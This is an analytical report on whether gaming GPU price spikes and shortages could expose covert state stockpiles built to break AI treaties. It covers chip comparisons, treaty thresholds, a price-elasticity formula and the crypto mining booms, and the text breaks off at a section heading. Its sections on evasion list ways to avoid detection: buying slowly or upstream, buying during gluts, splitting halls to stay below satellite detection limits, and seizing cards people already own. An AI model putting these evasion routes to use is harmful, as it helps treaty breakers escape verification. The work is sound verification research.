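# Retail price spikes and shortages as signals of bulk gaming GPU accumulation

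## Gaming graphics cards, AI agreements and hidden stockpiles

A gaming GPU (graphics processing unit), or consumer GPU, is a graphics card that manufacturers sell to the public for playing video games. The same kind of chip can also train AI models, because both tasks require an enormous number of small, similar calculations at the same time. The companies that build the largest AI systems mostly use data-centre GPUs, which are more expensive and go into servers. But tens of thousands of good gaming cards, wired together, would make a powerful AI computer.

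Researchers have drafted international agreements under which states would limit AI development, and most of these drafts rely on tracking data-centre chips to check compliance. Gaming cards largely escape this tracking. A state that signed such an agreement and meant to cheat could therefore buy gaming cards in bulk while hiding the purchase and its purpose, which is called covert accumulation here. The purchase might still be noticed, because if the cards come out of the supply that shops would otherwise sell, prices may rise and shops may sell out, and anyone could see these changes online.

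It is unclear whether an outsider could learn much about hidden stockpiles from retail price spikes and shortages. Gaming cards have run short several times for ordinary reasons, such as a cryptocurrency boom, and no public evidence ties any of those shortages to a secret state programme.

### How the two kinds of GPU differ

Nvidia's RTX 4090, its top gaming card from 2022, is closer in power to its H100, a data-centre GPU of the same generation, than the price gap suggests. In a white paper on the gaming card's design, Nvidia described its chip as second in power only to the H100.

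The cards differ more in their memory and connections than in the chips themselves. The faster server version of NVIDIA's H100 has 80 GB of memory, which the chip can read at 3.35 terabytes per second. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB and reads it at about 1 terabyte per second. H100s also exchange data over a dedicated link, NVLink, at 900 GB per second, while RTX 4090s use a PC's ordinary expansion slot, at roughly 64 GB per second. A large AI model does not fit into one card's memory, so the cards must repeatedly exchange partial results, and slow links leave them idle much of the time.

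Gaming cards are also bulky, and their fans suit a desktop case better than a server rack. Nvidia's driver licence forbids their use in data centres, though this is unlikely to deter a state that is already breaking a treaty. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that a substantial engineering effort could probably overcome the practical problems. Gaming GPUs would still be slower. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming GPUs in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035.

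### From the foundry to the shop

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes them. Board makers buy the chips, mount each one on a circuit board with memory and a cooler, and sell the cards under their own names. TweakTown's *GPU sales are experiencing a boom* lists Asus, MSI and Gigabyte among these board makers. The cards go to distributors, then to shops and to firms that assemble complete PCs.

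HotHardware's *Black Market GeForce RTX 4090 GPUs Plucked From Prebuilts Are Going Gangbusters* described sellers in China who took RTX 4090s out of ready-built PCs, often changed the coolers and sold the cards to AI buyers. A card recorded as part of an ordinary gaming PC sale can therefore end up in a server.

Chips are much easier to track at the top of the supply chain than at the bottom. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) base their confidence in chip tracking on a few bottlenecks. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the special packaging that frontier AI chips need, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory those chips use. The RTX 4090 needs neither that packaging nor that memory. Its supply chain still has bottlenecks, including the foundry, but after the board makers the cards go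 to a huge number of shops and buyers. A bulk buyer could buy cards anywhere along the way, including from a distributor, which wouldn't directly empty any shop shelves.

### What 30,000 cards amount to

The usual unit for comparing AI hardware is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100. How many RTX 4090s equal one H100 depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers.

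The H100's advertised speeds need to be halved before they are compared with the gaming card's. NVIDIA's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 1,979 trillion 16-bit ones, but both figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero in a fixed pattern. In a footnote to another edition of the sheet, NVIDIA (2024) states that the speeds are half as high without sparsity, which leaves 1,979 trillion for 8-bit work and about 989 trillion for 16-bit. For the gaming card, the *RTX 4090* page of the GPU rental company Vast.ai lists 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second, already without sparsity, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090* gives the same figure.

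Training in 16 bits involves multiplying many pairs of numbers and adding up the products. Keeping the running total in 16 bits as well introduces rounding errors, so developers usually keep it in 32 bits ("32-bit accumulation"). The RTX 4090 does this at half speed, 165.2 trillion operations per second instead of 330.3 trillion. The table applies both speeds, and the card's memory, to a purchase of 30,000 cards.

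| Basis of comparison | RTX 4090 | H100 | Cards per H100 | 30,000 cards, in H100s | Cards that exceed 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | 660.6 | 1,979 | 3.0 | about 10,000 | 48 |
| 16-bit speed, 32-bit accumulation | 165.2 | 989 | 6.0 | about 5,000 | 96 |
| Memory (GB) | 24 | 80 | 3.3 | 9,000 | 54 |

The last column matters because of a limit in the most detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require states to declare, and open to inspection, any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It also offers an alternative score, speed multiplied by the number of bits, which is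 15,824 for the H100 and about 5,285, a third as much, for the RTX 4090 at its 8-bit speed. The draft doesn't specify the accumulation format, so an inspector could justify counting either three or six RTX 4090s as one H100. The choice makes little difference here, because 54 cards exceed the memory limit however their speed is counted, and 30,000 cards exceed it more than 500 times over.

The cards would also be enough to break the central rule of Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need two years to reach that limit. If 30,000 RTX 4090s ran at only a tenth of their 16-bit speed because of slow links, a pessimistic assumption, they would still perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach it in a little over three weeks.

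At the card's launch price of $1,599, the purchase costs about $48 million, a modest sum for a state. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025. At that price, H100s would cost roughly $156 million to match the stockpile's 16-bit speed and $312 million to match its 8-bit speed. This fits IAPS's finding that high-end gaming GPUs are three to six times more cost-effective on theoretical performance.

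### How the proposals treat gaming cards

Existing export rules mostly let gaming cards through. Under the American rules as IAPS described them in 2024, the most powerful gaming GPUs needed a licence for China but qualified for a special exception because Nvidia neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, backers of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on monitoring exported chips, stress that it targets only data-centre GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the gap this leaves: export controls are based on the assumption that somebody can stop a restricted buyer from pooling weaker chips, but they provide no means of doing so.

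*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes the clearest case among the treaty proposals for leaving gaming cards alone. Its scheme would fit AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove to other countries what the chip has been doing. Aarne and Petrie think gaming GPUs could probably do without this processor, provided that reasonable efforts are made to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and that any one actor is prevented from stockpiling them. They decided against controls on new gaming cards because recalling the cards already in people's homes would be impractical and the gain would not justify the cost to trade.

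Koopmanschap and Barten put gaming GPUs out of scope and leave to later research whether these cards could produce violations. They warn that better hardware, and training methods that need less communication between chips, will over time let a given amount of computing run on gaming GPUs.

Scher and colleagues, by contrast, decline to draw a line between AI chips and other chips. Their definition of an AI chip may include hardware that wasn't designed for AI but can be effectively repurposed for it, and they look at the capacity of the whole cluster. A hall full of RTX 4090s would therefore fall under the agreement, and splitting it up to stay below the limit would be a breach.

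In their commentary, Scher and colleagues ask only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales "in excess of 1 H100-equivalent". If that threshold applies to each chip, no RTX 4090 sale would count, because the card falls well short of it on either speed. If it applies to each transaction, an order of seven cards would count on either speed, but so would many innocent orders. Scher and colleagues don't ask for a register of all such sales, partly because they expect few other chips to remain once inspectors have catalogued the large clusters. That seems reasonable for H100s, but nearly all gaming cards are outside such clusters.

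The disagreement is about how much computing is dangerous. Aarne and Petrie want to govern the frontier as it moves, because they think whoever has the most computing power will have the most capable AI and can defend against the rest. By that standard, 30,000 gaming cards matter very little. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 10,000 H100s would be about one in two thousand. Scher and colleagues think the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, which would make the same stockpile very dangerous.

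### The claim that bulk buying would be obvious

Aarne and Petrie's exemption for gaming GPUs depends on someone noticing a stockpile. They expect states and large companies not to use gaming GPUs at scale, because intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would probably catch them quickly. They also doubt that enough gaming GPUs exist for such an effort, and write that the larger the fraction one actor buys, "the more obvious such an effort would become". As a backstop, they suggest asking distributors at random for documents showing that a sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers.

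Scher and Thiergart (2024) reached a similar view in an earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They concede that pooled gaming GPUs would cause major problems for verification if they could carry out a large training run, but they think whistleblowers or state intelligence would probably detect the attempt.

These are passing remarks in long reports about other subjects, and neither comes with a calculation. Both reports mainly consider detection by spies, inspectors and insiders, and neither mentions shop prices. The idea that the public could spot a bulk purchase in market data extends the reports' claim, and it could be wrong even if the original claim is correct.

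Detecting the purchase matters because the later stages are easier to hide. If nobody tracks the cards and nobody can find the halls that house them, the purchase is one of the few events left to observe. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably conceal clusters of 5,000 AI chips each, so they recommend tracking chips over hunting for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably pick out computing facilities above about 10 megawatts and may fail below that. In the test they cite, an image classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all of those below, although there were only four. At 450 watts each, 30,000 RTX 4090s draw 13.5 megawatts before cooling, so putting them all in one hall would risk detection. Three halls of 10,000 cards would each stay well below 10 megawatts.

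How visible an order of 30,000 cards would be depends heavily on whether it is compared with shipments of all graphics cards or only of the model being bought. *Shipments of graphics add-in boards decline in Q1 of 24* (Dow, 2024) reports Jon Peddie Research's count of 8.7 million graphics cards shipped worldwide in the first quarter of 2024. The order would be a third of one per cent of that total, a negligible share. But most of those cards were cheaper models that a stockpiler would not want. If, for illustration, one card in fifty was an RTX 4090, the order would take 17 per cent of a quarter's supply of that model, which seems hard to miss, or 4 per cent if the buyer spread it over a year.

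A single covert buyer would presumably work through many companies in several countries, each buying an unremarkable share. Together, the purchases might still strain supply, but nobody looking at the individual orders would see one large customer. This is the best argument for looking at prices, because they respond to total demand, whoever places the orders.

### A forecast of stockpiling from 2024

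The IAPS report is the most careful attempt to estimate how many gaming GPUs a determined state could collect. It covers Chinese actors evading American export controls rather than a treaty, and it simulates three scenarios to 2035.

In the baseline scenario, the stockpiler imports gaming GPUs legally and tries not to provoke stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if the controls on Chinese chip making largely succeeded and policy on gaming GPUs stayed roughly the same. In the "massive investment" scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible and offered it as an upper bound. Under "improved enforcement", legal access shrinks and the stockpiler has to supplement its legal purchases through illicit trade.

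IAPS estimated that a well-resourced effort could gather hundreds of thousands of gaming GPUs, or even millions, within ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the number by roughly a factor of three. It expected such a stockpile to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing power as it then anticipated for GPT-5. It also expected the stockpile to supply at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, and thought Chinese actors would have little reason to build one if domestic production went well. These comparisons are now dated, as is the guess about how fast gaming and AI GPUs would diverge, but the estimate of how many cards a patient buyer could obtain depends less on them.

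It is also hard to reconcile with Aarne and Petrie's doubt that enough cards exist. Accumulating a million cards over ten years would take 25,000 a quarter, slightly fewer than the 30,000-card order above. That is 0.3 per cent of all graphics cards shipped at the early 2024 rate, and 14 per cent of the top model on the illustrative assumption that it makes up one in fifty cards. A stockpile of 300,000 would need only 7,500 cards a quarter, or about 4 per cent of the top model.

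IAPS dismissed the massive investment scenario because imports on that scale would probably prompt the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, to step in. Aarne and Petrie make a similar argument, that buying too large a share would attract attention. But the stockpiler in the baseline scenario anticipates this and keeps its purchases small enough to avoid provoking a response.

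## How a bulk order reaches the retail price, and when it does not

A large order for gaming GPUs usually empties shelves before it raises prices, and some large orders do neither. Suppose a covert buyer starts taking 10,000 cards of one top model a month, on top of what ordinary customers buy. After three months the buyer has 30,000 cards. The signs visible to an outsider depend on how the supply chain absorbs the orders.

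### From the warehouse to the shop price

At first, bulk orders affect neither retail prices nor availability, because distributors and shops fill them from spare cards in their warehouses. While deliveries continue, the extra orders only run down these reserves. If the reserves equal a month's sales of, say, 60,000 cards, the covert buyer could carry on for six months before emptying them. In the weeks after a launch, when shops sell every card on the day it arrives, the same orders would cause a shortage at once.

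List prices do not show a shortage because they stay at the level Nvidia recommends at launch, even when sellers charge more. In early 2022, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia*, buyers of new cards at the online shop Newegg were paying an average of 50 per cent above list price. The RTX 3070 cost $860, which was $360 (72 per cent) more than Nvidia recommended.

Once the reserves are gone, a shop can raise its price until demand falls to match its deliveries, or it can keep the price and sell out. Large retailers often keep the price. *Prices and Supply Disruptions during Natural Disasters* (Cavallo, Cavallo and Rigobon, 2013) tracked daily prices and availability at one large supermarket in Chile around the 2010 earthquake and another in Japan around the 2011 earthquake. The number of goods on sale fell by 32 per cent in Chile, reaching its low after 61 days, and by 17 per cent in Japan, after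 18 days. Prices barely rose for six months in Chile and four in Japan, even for goods that had sold out.

The reasons seem to have differed. In Chile the supermarket changed its prices much less often after the earthquake, which fits the theory that shops fear angering their customers, though the government was also threatening to prosecute anyone who overcharged for staples. In Japan the supermarket changed prices as often as before, and Cavallo and colleagues put more weight on its difficulty restocking. A shop that charges extra for a graphics card risks less outrage than one that charges extra for powdered milk, so card prices should rise sooner than the supermarkets' prices did.

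Evidence that includes electronics supports this. In *What Can Stockouts Tell Us About Inflation?*, Cavallo and Kryvtsov (2022) tracked almost two million products during the pandemic on the websites of 70 large retailers in seven countries, including China and the United States. After an unexpected rise in stockouts, inflation in that category of goods peaked in about a month, and the effect was small and lasted about three months. When the share of products out of stock doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, annualised inflation rose by 1.6 percentage points, which amounts to a price rise of about 0.4 per cent over three months. This is an average over broad categories, and the price of one sold-out graphics card could behave very differently. Still, in ordinary shops, stock levels look like an earlier and stronger signal than prices.

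A count of "out of stock" labels misses products that a retailer has removed from its website. Cavallo and Kryvtsov, who distinguish these two kinds of stockout, found that American retailers had removed about 30 per cent of their products by the end of April 2020. Gaming cards are imported in most countries, and at one large American retailer imported goods stayed out of stock about a week longer than domestic ones and kept getting more expensive after they returned.

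Prices react faster in the resale market. Someone who bought a card at list price can offer it online for whatever another person will pay, and has no regular customers to offend. The marginal buyer's willingness to pay sets the price. If 60,000 people want the card each month and only 50,000 cards are left for them, the price has to rise until the 10,000 least eager drop out. Shops that keep to the list price leave this adjustment to resellers, so the premium appears on auction sites and in the grey market (resale outside the channels the manufacturer authorises), while the shops still list the old price but have no stock.

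Board makers and distributors can then charge more for their next deliveries, because shops will pay it. Restocking itself can also become more expensive. In the model Cavallo and Kryvtsov use, a shop that has sold out places a larger order and pays more per unit. The higher unit cost represents the expense of finding other suppliers or rerouting trucks. Shop prices catch up at this stage.

Extra supply comes last because new chips from TSMC take months to make, and Nvidia will order more only if it believes the demand will still be there when they arrive. Even when supply improves, the improvement may not extend to the top model, which a stockpiler would probably want. In one of its price surveys, Gamers Nexus found 58 listings of current cards in stock at list price, up from 13 in early June. The RTX 5090, the top model, was the only GPU with none, and the only one whose average price had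 risen.

Stockouts also distort the prices that observers record. TechSpot (2026), for example, compares graphics card prices across ten countries using the lowest price among cards in stock. If the cheapest version of a model sells out, this figure rises even though no shop has changed a price. If every version sells out, the shortage is at its worst, but there is no price to record.

### A formula for the price rise

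How far the price rises depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to it, which economists measure with elasticities. When the price rises by 1 per cent, the demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall, and the supply elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity offered for sale grows.

Let Q be normal sales per month, X the covert buyer's extra purchases per month, d the demand elasticity and s the supply elasticity. If the price rises by a small fraction r, ordinary customers buy about Q(1 − dr) cards and sellers supply about Q(1 + sr). The market balances when the cards bought equal the cards supplied:

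Q(1 − dr) + X = Q(1 + sr)

Subtracting Q(1 − dr) from both sides leaves X = Q(d + s)r, and so

r = (X ÷ Q) ÷ (d + s)

The percentage change in price equals the covert buyer's extra purchases, as a share of normal sales, divided by the sum of the elasticities of demand (d) and supply (s). Some of the buyer's cards come from customers who give up on buying and the rest from extra production, in the ratio d to s. If neither customers nor producers respond much to price, the price has to rise a lot to fill the order.

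A small loss of supply can raise food prices sharply. Roberts and Schlenker (2013), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, estimated how the American ethanol mandate affected the prices of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. The mandate diverted about 5 per cent of the calories the world grows in these crops. If a third of those calories returned as animal feed, the net loss was about 3.3 per cent and the estimated price rise was 20 per cent. Dividing the loss by the price rise implies that the sizes of the supply and demand elasticities add up to only about 0.17. Demand for graphics cards should respond far more to price, because people can put off buying a card much longer than they can put off eating.

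### What the elasticities might be

There seems to be no published estimate of either elasticity for graphics cards, so any value has to come from related goods. *Estimating Demand Elasticities in a Differentiated Product Industry* (1997) examined personal computers sold in the United States from 1977 to 1988 and found that demand elasticities differed between models and over time, and were higher for new models. A single model probably has a higher elasticity than computers as a whole, since buyers who find one model overpriced can choose another.

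Customers say they would do much the same today. Futurum Research's *PC Pricing & Demand Under Pressure*, a survey commissioned by Microsoft, asked 462 PC buyers how they would react to price rises of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Most said they would wait, choose a lower specification or buy refurbished rather than leave the market. In each case, the maker of an expensive graphics card loses a sale, at least for the moment. But customers who wait come back, so delayed purchases soften a shortage but also prolong it. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people actually buy, and Microsoft has an interest in the PC market looking resilient.

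The nearest thing to a measurement for gaming GPUs comes from the rental market. In May 2026 a developer released software for mining the cryptocurrency Pearl, and miners rushed to rent cards on Vast.ai. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, estimates that they rented 740 of the platform's roughly 2,000 cheaper machines. The share of these machines in use rose from 57 to 94 per cent, and rents rose by 38 per cent. To separate mining from the general growth in AI demand, Basu used data-centre GPU rents as a control series, meaning the price of a comparable product that the suspected buyer would not want. Those rents rose by 15 per cent, which leaves 23 percentage points attributable to mining. This holds only if both rents would otherwise have risen by the same percentage, which Basu acknowledges is unproven.

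The elasticity estimate depends on what counts as normal sales. The 740 machines were 37 per cent of everything on offer, and dividing 37 by 23 gives a sum of 1.6. But customers had been renting only about 1,140 machines, so the miners added 65 per cent to normal rentals, which gives a sum of 2.8. The higher value fits the definition of Q better, but it also reflects hundreds of idle machines that were ready to rent, and a shop in a shortage has no such reserve.

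The price data are shaky too. Basu reports that RTX 3090 rents rose 31 per cent in one place and 90 per cent in another, over periods that don't match. A rise of 90 per cent would put the elasticity sum below 1. These figures are also for rents, whereas a stockpiler buys cards. A sum of 1.5 is a defensible guess for new cards, but 0.75 or 3 would be hard to rule out.

### Thirty thousand cards, bought quickly or slowly

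The following illustrative example assumes that one top model normally sells 60,000 cards a month worldwide, since no public source gives a monthly figure for a single model. This is close to the earlier assumption of one in fifty of the about 2.9 million graphics cards shipped each month.

A buyer who takes 30,000 cards over three months adds 10,000 a month, or 16.7 per cent of normal sales. Dividing by 1.5 gives a price rise of about 11 per cent. If the buyer spreads the same order over 24 months, it adds only 1,250 cards a month, or 2.1 per cent of sales, and the price rises by about 1.4 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for a country with a fifth of world sales and for all graphics cards together.

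| Market | Normal sales per month | Sum of elasticities | Price rise if bought over 3 months | Price rise if bought over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top model, worldwide | 60,000 | 1.5 | 11% | 1.4% |
| Top model, one country, no extra imports | 12,000 | 1.5 | 56% | 6.9% |
| Top model, one country, imports respond | 12,000 | 4 | 21% | 2.6% |
| All graphics cards, worldwide | 2.9 million | 1.5 | 0.2% | 0.03% |

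A bulk purchase made in a single country raises prices there much more than one spread across several countries, provided that the country is cut off from other markets. Otherwise, traders bring in cards from places where they are cheaper, which raises the national supply elasticity and spreads the price rise to other countries. The third row therefore uses a sum of 4, which is also an assumption. Export controls or high tariffs would bring the price rise closer to the one in the second row. The last row shows why an index of all graphics card prices would be useless for detecting bulk purchases.

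The formula is most accurate for small changes. If the elasticities are 1 for demand and 0.5 for supply at every price, an exact calculation gives a price rise of 12 per cent instead of 11 for the world market, and 87 per cent instead of 56 for the isolated country. In the worldwide case, uncertainty about the elasticities matters more than this error. If they sum to 3, the three-month purchase raises the price by less than 6 per cent, and if they sum to 0.75, by 22 per cent.

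Using the same elasticities for both speeds probably understates the difference between their price effects. Factories can barely increase output within three months. If supply does not respond at all and the demand elasticity is 1, the fast purchase raises the price by 17 per cent. Over two years, Nvidia can build the extra demand into its production plans, and a supply elasticity of 2 would cut the effect of the slow purchase to 0.7 per cent. The fast purchase then raises the price 24 times as much as the slow one, compared with eight times in the table.

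The formula also assumes that prices are free to move and that nobody draws on reserves. Full warehouses would delay or even prevent the 11 per cent rise. If shops held to the list price, the shortage would lead to stockouts and higher resale prices instead. The slow purchase would add about $22 to the launch price of an RTX 4090, which an ordinary discount could hide. Even the 11 per cent rise might not stand out if prices normally fluctuate a lot.

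### How hoarding magnifies a shortage

So far we have assumed that only the covert buyer buys more than usual, but in a real shortage other people do too. Those who expect a card to become scarce or expensive buy it early, and resellers buy it to sell later.

Shop prices that are slow to rise encourage hoarding, as *A Sticky-Price View of Hoarding* (Hansman, Hong and colleagues, 2023) found for rice in the United States in 2008. India had banned rice exports in late 2007, and world prices roughly quadrupled by the following spring, but American shop prices stayed almost flat. From mid-April to mid-May, the average shop sold over 11,000 ounces of rice a week, compared with just under 8,000 normally. In the peak week, sales were more than 65 per cent above average. Nearly all of the extra buying came before shop prices rose, and sales fell back once they did.

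The shops and products with the most stockpiling later had the largest price increases, which suggests that some customers expected prices to rise. Hansman and colleagues tested how much of the hoarding such speculation could explain, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Their estimate was just over 0.1, which they regard as a lower bound, so most of the buying was probably a precaution against uncertain prices. Speculation may well play a larger part for graphics cards, because a card bought at list price is easier to resell at a profit than a sack of rice.

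Hoarders could buy more cards than the covert buyer. American shops sold about 40 per cent more rice than usual during those weeks. If graphics card buyers reacted half as strongly, they would buy 12,000 extra cards a month in the example, compared with the covert buyer's 10,000. The price would then rise by about 24 per cent, instead of the 11 per cent caused by the covert buyer alone. An observer who used the formula to estimate purchases from the price would conclude that somebody was collecting 22,000 cards a month, more than twice the true figure.

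Shops can magnify a shortage in a similar way when suppliers ration deliveries. Suppose four shops each want 25 cards, and a distributor has 80 to share out in proportion to orders. Each shop gets 20. If one shop orders 50 instead, it gets 32 and the others get 16 each, which gives them a reason to inflate their orders too. If all four order 50, each gets 20 again, but the distributor receives orders for 200 cards when customers want only 100. *Supply Chain Networks* (2026) models this game across networks of suppliers, assuming that orders cost nothing until delivery. In that model, inflated orders can spread a shortage to suppliers that had no physical shortage. Order books are therefore a poor measure of how many cards are missing.

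In the mining boom that began in late 2020, prices rose far more than the number of cards miners bought would suggest, so nobody could have worked out the miners' purchases from the price alone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*, miners may have taken about 10 per cent of the supply of discrete GPUs over a year and a half. With an elasticity sum of 1.5, that implies a price rise of about 7 per cent. But in the first quarter of 2021, high-end cards, those with list prices of $649 or more, sold for $1,358 on average. Gamers also wanted many more cards at the time, and the miners' share was probably higher for some models and months, so hoarding need not explain much of the gap.

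Hoarding can also mislead observers about when the covert buying happened. People who stock up early buy less later, and resellers eventually have to sell, so the price may fall while the covert buyer is still buying. The fall would look like the end of an ordinary panic.

### Purchases that shop prices miss

Slow buying is the most obvious way to accumulate GPUs without noticeably affecting retail prices or stock, and the patient stockpiler in IAPS's baseline scenario relies on it. But some fast purchases would also have little effect in shops.

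One kind of bulk order is placed higher up the supply chain. If a buyer takes cards that a board maker or distributor had meant for shops, the shops receive fewer and the shortage still reaches them, but later. If a factory makes additional cards for the buyer, the shops receive as many as before and their prices need not move. Outsiders may learn little about such sales even when they are legal and openly advertised, as with Nvidia's mining-only cards, a separate product line without display outputs. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, had to infer the number sold from about $550 million of reported revenue and guesses about prices and the mix of models. The resulting estimate was between 460,000 and 640,000 cards, which Xing considers too low.

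A purchase may also coincide with a glut. When cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022, Fortune (2022) reported that miners might be dumping their cards on the second-hand market. Suppose that such sales add 30 per cent to the supply of a model. With an elasticity sum of 1.5, the price falls by about 20 per cent. If a covert buyer takes the usual 10,000 cards a month, it falls by about 9 per cent instead. To detect the buyer, an observer would have to know how far the price should have fallen, which is much harder than noticing a spike.

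A covert buyer can acquire cards that have already left the shops. IAPS cites reports that Chinese resellers were stockpiling gaming GPUs. If a state bought such a stockpile, any rise in shop prices would have come when the resellers built it up, perhaps months earlier and for purely commercial reasons. The sale to the state would affect shops only if the resellers restocked or if the gamers they would have supplied turned to shops instead.

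A state could also take over cards that people and companies in the country already own. Mining of the currency Pearl gives an idea of how much computing capacity owners can redirect quickly. Basu estimated that by the end of May 2026, about three months after Pearl's launch, its network had capacity equivalent to 320,000 RTX 3090s. In the mining pool that Basu examined, about 60 per cent of the machines ran at speeds typical of the RTX 3060 to RTX 3090 or the A100, an older data-centre GPU. These chips date from 2020 and 2021, so most of the machines probably contained cards bought years before. The owners mined for profit, and a government would have to pay or compel them. Seizing thousands of cards would be hard to keep secret, but it would show up in shop data only if the owners bought replacements.

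## What the cryptocurrency mining booms did to prices

Miners of the cryptocurrency Ether bought millions of gaming GPUs in 2017–18 and again in 2020–22. These purchases have the fullest public record of any bulk buying of gaming GPUs. Prices at least doubled in both booms. There is still no agreed figure for how many cards the miners bought.

### Why miners wanted gaming cards

Ether is the currency of Ethereum, a computer network that keeps a shared record of payments. Until September 2022, miners competed to add each new batch of payments by solving a puzzle through trial and error. A card's hashrate is the number of guesses, or hashes, it makes per second. The Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), which reprints a complaint by Nvidia's investors, puts the reward at roughly two Ether every 13 seconds. When more miners joined, the network made the puzzle harder to keep that interval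 constant, so a miner's income depended on their share of all the guesses.

Peddie explains in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales* that the mining puzzle relied on the fast connection between a graphics chip and its memory, which gaming cards already had. Bitcoin miners had long since moved to custom chips.

Mining let a buyer treat a graphics card as an investment. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) lists an RTX 3080 as earning $11.75 a day in early September 2021, before electricity costs. At that rate, the card would have paid for itself in 60 days at its list price of $699, or in 141 days at that summer's average resale price of $1,661. Even the resale price was attractive to buyers who expected Ether to hold its value, and few gamers would outbid them.

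### The boom of 2017–18

Ether cost less than $10 at the start of 2017 and nearly $800 a year later, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *The Ethereum Effect* (2018) describes two waves of card shortages. In the summer of 2017, some mid-range and high-end cards doubled in price, and Nvidia's GTX 1070 and AMD's RX 580 were almost impossible to find for more than a month. The cheapest and most expensive cards were hardly affected.

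The second wave, in early 2018, raised prices across the market. The GTX 1060 and 1070 and AMD's RX 570 and 580 doubled or tripled in price. AMD's Vega 56, with a list price of $400, cost about $1,000. The faster GTX 1080 and 1080 Ti rose by only a few hundred dollars. Most cards stayed in stock this time, which Tom's Hardware attributed to the higher prices and to better stock management by shops and manufacturers.

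Cryptocurrency miners emptied shelves in one wave of buying. In the other, which was the worse shortage, they mainly raised prices, so someone watching only stock levels could have missed it. By May 2018, less than a year after the first wave, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, was telling investors that supply was easing and prices were returning to normal.

Total shipments barely reflected the mining boom. According to Computer Graphics World's *JPR on Q4 2017 Add-In Board Market* (2018), the market research firm Jon Peddie Research found that graphics card shipments fell by 4.6 per cent in the last quarter of 2017, close to the ten-year average fall of 4.4 per cent for that quarter. Miners were competing with gamers for roughly the same number of cards, so prices rose.

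### The boom of 2020–22

Nvidia launched the RTX 3080 in September 2020, and it sold out immediately. The price of ether was already rising, and went from about $240 in mid-2020 to a peak of $4,000 in May 2021. The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage* reported RTX 3080s selling for as much as $2,400, a premium of 243 per cent. Early in 2022 the average premium at Newegg was still 50 per cent, so the shortage lasted well over a year.

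In the best-known estimate of the miners' share, Jon Peddie calculated that about 25 per cent of the graphics cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021 went to miners and speculators, or about 700,000 high-end and mid-range cards worth some $500 million. If 700,000 cards were 25 per cent of shipments, the total was 2.8 million. That total probably includes only high-end and mid-range cards, since the whole market shipped 8.7 million cards in the first quarter of 2024.

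Peddie inferred the number from the attach rate, the number of graphics cards sold per PC sold. Dedicated miners rarely buy PCs to go with their cards, so their purchases push the rate up. The rate had fallen to 25 per cent before jumping to 50, and Peddie attributed the excess over the normal trend to mining. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed normal rate. If that rate was 37.5 per cent, miners bought 25 per cent of all cards, and if it was 25 per cent, they bought half.

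The method also counts resellers, as well as gamers who put a new card in an old PC. Peddie admits it was less precise than in 2017, because a general shortage of parts had brought in resellers whose software bought cards the moment they appeared online. These resellers also supplied some of the miners.

Mining was not the only reason for the high prices. During the pandemic more people wanted a good computer at home, while a worldwide shortage of semiconductors limited production. The cost of memory, voltage regulators and other parts also rose, in some cases by 70 per cent within months. Peddie thought demand from people working at home should have been met by mid-2021, and mainly blamed miners, speculators and automated buying.

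Rising costs alone cannot account for the premiums. Even if the parts other than the graphics chip made up half the price of an RTX 3080, and their cost rose by 70 per cent, the card's price would rise by only 35 per cent. The premium that summer averaged 138 per cent. The effect of miners on prices is harder to separate from that of housebound gamers, because both groups wanted the same cards at the same time.

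A purchase of 30,000 cards is small by comparison, at about 4 per cent of the 700,000 that Peddie estimated for one quarter and 1 per cent of the high-end and mid-range cards shipped. On the generous assumption that miners caused the RTX 3080's entire premium, buying 30,000 cards in a single quarter would have raised the price by a proportional 6 per cent or so. A buyer who wanted only one model would have raised that model's price more, as the elasticity formula implies, but in 2021 shoppers were already seeing prices more than double.

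### Which cards followed the price of Ether

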